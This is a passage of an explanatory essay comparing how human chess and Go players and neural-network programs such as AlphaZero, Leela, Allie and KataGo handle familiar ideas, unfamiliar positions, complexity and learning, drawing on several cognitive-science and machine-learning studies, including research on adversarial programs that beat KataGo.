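In expert iteration, the network's initial output also guides the search, but its influence shrinks as trials accumulate. These players' first impressions seem to have lost much less of their influence. The comparison broadly holds, since fast judgment guides slow analysis in both people and programs, but a person's slow analysis may be less reliable at correcting the first idea.

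*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) found that the effect has limits. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved away from it. A familiar idea is hardest to abandon when it works, because players then have no sign that a better one exists.

The two-mate problem would be an unfair test of a network unless the instructions were changed. Ruoss and colleagues' networks, for instance, learned to treat every forced mate as a certain win, so their training did not favor the shorter one. Bilalić and colleagues' second set of problems would be more suitable, because the familiar move gives a clear advantage and a less familiar move gives a larger one. The closest existing result for a network comes from puzzles that Leela's policy network solves in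 its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. There, however, the solution is displaced by a general preference for safe moves rather than by one familiar winning idea.

### Outside familiar territory

Experts also do worse with kinds of positions they know less about. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), the same three psychologists tested players who specialized in different openings. With positions from their own openings, players remembered pieces and solved problems about as well as people rated 200 points, or one standard deviation, higher.

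The players also considered more moves in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones, but followed them less far. A player who has no ready idea can search more widely for one. A policy network on its own has no comparable adjustment. It may produce less certain probabilities, but a person or a program has to decide how to respond to them.

Networks can still apply much of what they have learned to unfamiliar positions. Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on games made of random legal moves, which look nothing like human play. Its first choice was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, and 96.6 per cent of the time when the king was in check and few moves were allowed. Allie receives only the list of moves and has to keep track of the pieces itself, much like a person playing blindfold. Memorizing whole positions could hardly explain these results. But a legal move can be a terrible one, so the test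 shows only that Allie's grasp of the rules extends beyond ordinary games.

In 2025, Anna Mészáros and colleagues reported that a chess transformer with 270 million parameters found good moves in puzzles unlike its training data. It also adapted to some extent to games that start with the back-row pieces shuffled, but played them less well than programs that search. Researchers could use the same games to compare how much playing strength people and networks lose when the starting position is unfamiliar.

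### Strange strategies that beat Go programs

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, has failed dramatically on unfamiliar positions. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program specifically to beat it. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, even though KataGo was using enough search to play at a superhuman level. The attacking program did not play well by ordinary standards. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

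People could learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, without computer help during the games.

The candidate masters missed the mate but still had a winning position, whereas KataGo misjudged a large part of the board and lost. Search did not correct this mistake, probably because KataGo's network misjudged the later positions in the same way. A search that relies on a network's evaluations can correct a mistake only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

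People may have such weaknesses too. The attacking program had a huge number of games to find out what KataGo got wrong, and KataGo did not learn from its losses during those games. No human champion has ever faced an opponent under those conditions. A person would also notice after a few strange defeats that something was wrong.

### How each side recovers

Once the familiar mate was impossible, every strong player found the shorter one. But the earlier idea still slowed players down. Those who had first seen the version with both mates took an average of 78 seconds to solve the second version, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had seen only the second, even though they had spent longer with nearly the same position.

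If a policy network receives only the current position, the puzzles it has just processed don't affect its answer, but it also can't correct a mistake by processing the position again.

A person who has missed the shorter mate can learn from seeing it once. Similarly, but on a larger scale, Pelrine learned a strategy by studying another program's games and then used it successfully himself. In contrast, KataGo's developers and other researchers trained it further on games and positions that involved the attack. This helped against known attacks, but Tom Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that newly trained attackers could still beat the improved versions.

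### Keeping a position complicated

People can also cope with their limits by avoiding positions that are hard to calculate. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 tournament games between engines such as Stockfish and Leela.

For each position, they drew a network linking pieces that attack or defend one another, and linking pieces to the empty squares they control. They defined tension as the network's largest eigenvalue, which measures how quickly the number of routes from piece to piece grows as the routes get longer. Tension is 1 for two pieces linked only to each other, 2 for a queen attacking four otherwise unconnected pieces, and 3 for four pieces that are all linked to one another. In a tense position, one capture can affect many other pieces.

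Tension peaked higher in the human games than in the engine games but fell faster afterwards. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the peak to opening theory, which often leads to crowded positions that players have studied in advance. Once the grandmasters had to rely on their own calculation, they tended to exchange pieces and simplify the position. The engines kept more pieces on the board and stayed in complicated positions longer.

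Among people, total tension over a game rose steadily with rating. It was slightly higher in rapid games than in blitz, and higher still in classical games. This is consistent with players accepting as much complexity as they have the skill and time to handle.

High tension alone doesn't indicate skill, because games of random moves also have a lot of it. Total tension also depends on the length of the game, and human games usually end earlier. Because the engines were searching throughout, the study shows a difference between people and complete programs, but it can't show whether a policy network playing alone would keep positions as complicated.

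### Learning from games and from examples

People who practised four-in-a-row planned about one ply further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns. A program that learns the same game the way AlphaZero did would normally run the same number of trials per move throughout training, so its improvement has to come through its network. Its search may still reach further as it learns, because a better network directs fewer trials to bad moves. Deeper look-ahead in a program can therefore result from better judgment, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest the same may be true in people.

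People and networks start learning four-in-a-row with very different knowledge. An adult who hears the rules can work out immediately that three in a row is a threat, whereas an AlphaZero-style program has to learn this from the results of its searches and games. People's early mistakes came largely from failing to notice something they already understood. A similar rise in playing strength can therefore come from better attention in people and from acquiring basic knowledge in networks.

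Knowledge can also pass from a network to people. In a 2025 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not seem to use. They compared the network's activations on lines of play that its search selected with those on lines it rejected, looking for directions in the activations that separated the two. They then picked out positions that illustrated each concept.

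Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The study was small and had no comparison group that practised on ordinary positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task or to AlphaZero's style.

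The grandmasters learned from a few dozen examples at most, while AlphaZero needed millions of games. The grandmasters needed so few because they already understood chess extremely well and could ask themselves why each move worked. They also saw how the play continued, which the policy network's training target does not include. A person can use a line of moves to work out the reason for a judgment and then apply it elsewhere, whereas the policy network has to learn what the positions have in common by adjusting its parameters over many examples.
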